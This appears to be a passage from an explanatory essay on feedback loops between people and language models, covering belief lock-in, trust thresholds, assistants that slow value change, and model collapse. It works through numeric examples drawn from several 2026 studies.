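Knowing where each report came from could help people avoid this mistake, but it may not be enough. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models reports labeled as either new observations or repeats of earlier ones. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeats shifted the models' answers by about as much as going from 50% to 73% certainty. Training the models specifically to ignore repeats cut this shift by about 90%, and they still responded to new evidence. In everyday life, though, chatbot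 answers rarely come with a label saying that they repeat what users believe.

People don't always follow a machine even when they should. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) examined groups in which everyone saw the same AI prediction about whether a news story was true. The AI was accurate enough that perfectly rational people would all have followed it, but complete agreement was rare. The prediction still influenced the groups, because when it was wrong, their consensus was right much less than half the time. Partial trust may also be enough for lock-in, since the example with 101 agents required a trust level of only 0.15.

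That example also assumes that the language model's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the language model in the example divided a total trust of 1 among its 100 users, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the result would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.15, well below the threshold. The result would be the same with a million users. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers' training methods work more like a fixed trust per person or a fixed total, and we can't determine that from their mathematical model.

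In this model, conversation between people makes lock-in easier. The researchers' general theorem applies to any pattern of trust, so it also covers people who talk only among themselves. If ten friends each trust the other nine only slightly, at 0.15, their shared confidence grows by a factor of 9 × 0.15, or 1.35, every round, so they would lock in without any AI. Groups do sometimes talk themselves into mistakes, but the model seems to make this far too easy. People probably discount repeated opinions better than the model assumes, at least when they know each other.

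Real groups can also bring in ideas that the model leaves out. AI reduced variety in many of the brainstorming experiments, but *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of networks that repeatedly revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while those that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

Fact-checking protects against lock-in less than it might seem, because every agent in the lock-in model already makes a new measurement in every round. More accurate measurements would improve the early estimate, but later measurements would still lose influence above the threshold. Checking helps more if it changes how much people trust the language model. In the example with 101 agents, if people caught it making mistakes and lowered their trust from 0.15 to 0.06, the result would fall to 0.9, just under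 the threshold.

Developers can also train models on evidence that doesn't come from users, such as the results of chess games or the output of proof-checking software. A model that relied mostly on such sources would give little weight to users' opinions, so the loop would be weak. This works for chess and mathematics, but no experiment or proof checker can settle whether population decline would be good.

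### Models with stubborn people and changing conditions

Later mathematical models include some of what the lock-in model leaves out. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that people talk to each other through an AI tool that edits their posts. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the edited opinions of the people they follow.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 100, so that a post at 50 reads as 55. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20%, the group settles at about 64 under the equation, a shift almost three times as large as a single edit. If they give it 50%, the group settles at about 55. Each person's original view keeps pulling them back, so opinions don't keep moving to the extreme as they did in the simulation with 100 agents. Tsirtsis and colleagues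 also found in simulations on real social networks that repeated contact can increase the effect of a small bias.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), each person has an assistant that learns their values. Those values change through random exploration, the influence of others, and experience of what works in current conditions. The assistant pulls the person back towards its estimate of their values, which is always somewhat out of date.

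For example, suppose that conditions change steadily and that experience closes a tenth of the gap between a person's values and current conditions at each step. Without an assistant, the person's values would end up ten steps behind. Now add an assistant that closes a fifth of the gap between the person's values and its picture of them. If the assistant updates this picture slowly, by 5% per step, the person ends up 50 steps behind. If it updates by 50%, the lag is only 14 steps. (This calculation leaves out random exploration and assumes that other people lag by the same amount.)

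In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people get stuck with their own old values rather than adopting the machine's. An assistant that agrees with its user can therefore hold back change without introducing any new ideas. In the model, the risk of getting stuck was highest when the assistant's influence stayed fixed as conditions changed, and a more adaptive assistant reduced it.

### When influenced people become training data

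Developers already have a reason to keep AI text out of their training data. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose rare words and unusual ideas, a problem known as *model collapse*. Developers can filter out AI text, keep older collections or pay people to write new text.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that none of this helps if people have changed. When a podcast guest says "meticulous" because they picked it up from ChatGPT, the recording is still human speech, which a filter for AI text isn't designed to remove. Older collections avoid the problem, but they don't include what people think about anything recent.

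Yakura and colleagues go further and conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent check on what models learn. This is a lot to infer from changes in how often people say a few dozen words, especially since people and developers both turned away from "delve" within a couple of years. To measure the whole loop, researchers could randomly assign some groups to write with a model and others to write alone, train a new model on each group's writing, and repeat the process with new people. If an idea from the first model became more common in each generation of assisted groups but not in the unassisted ones, it would have passed from the model to people and back.
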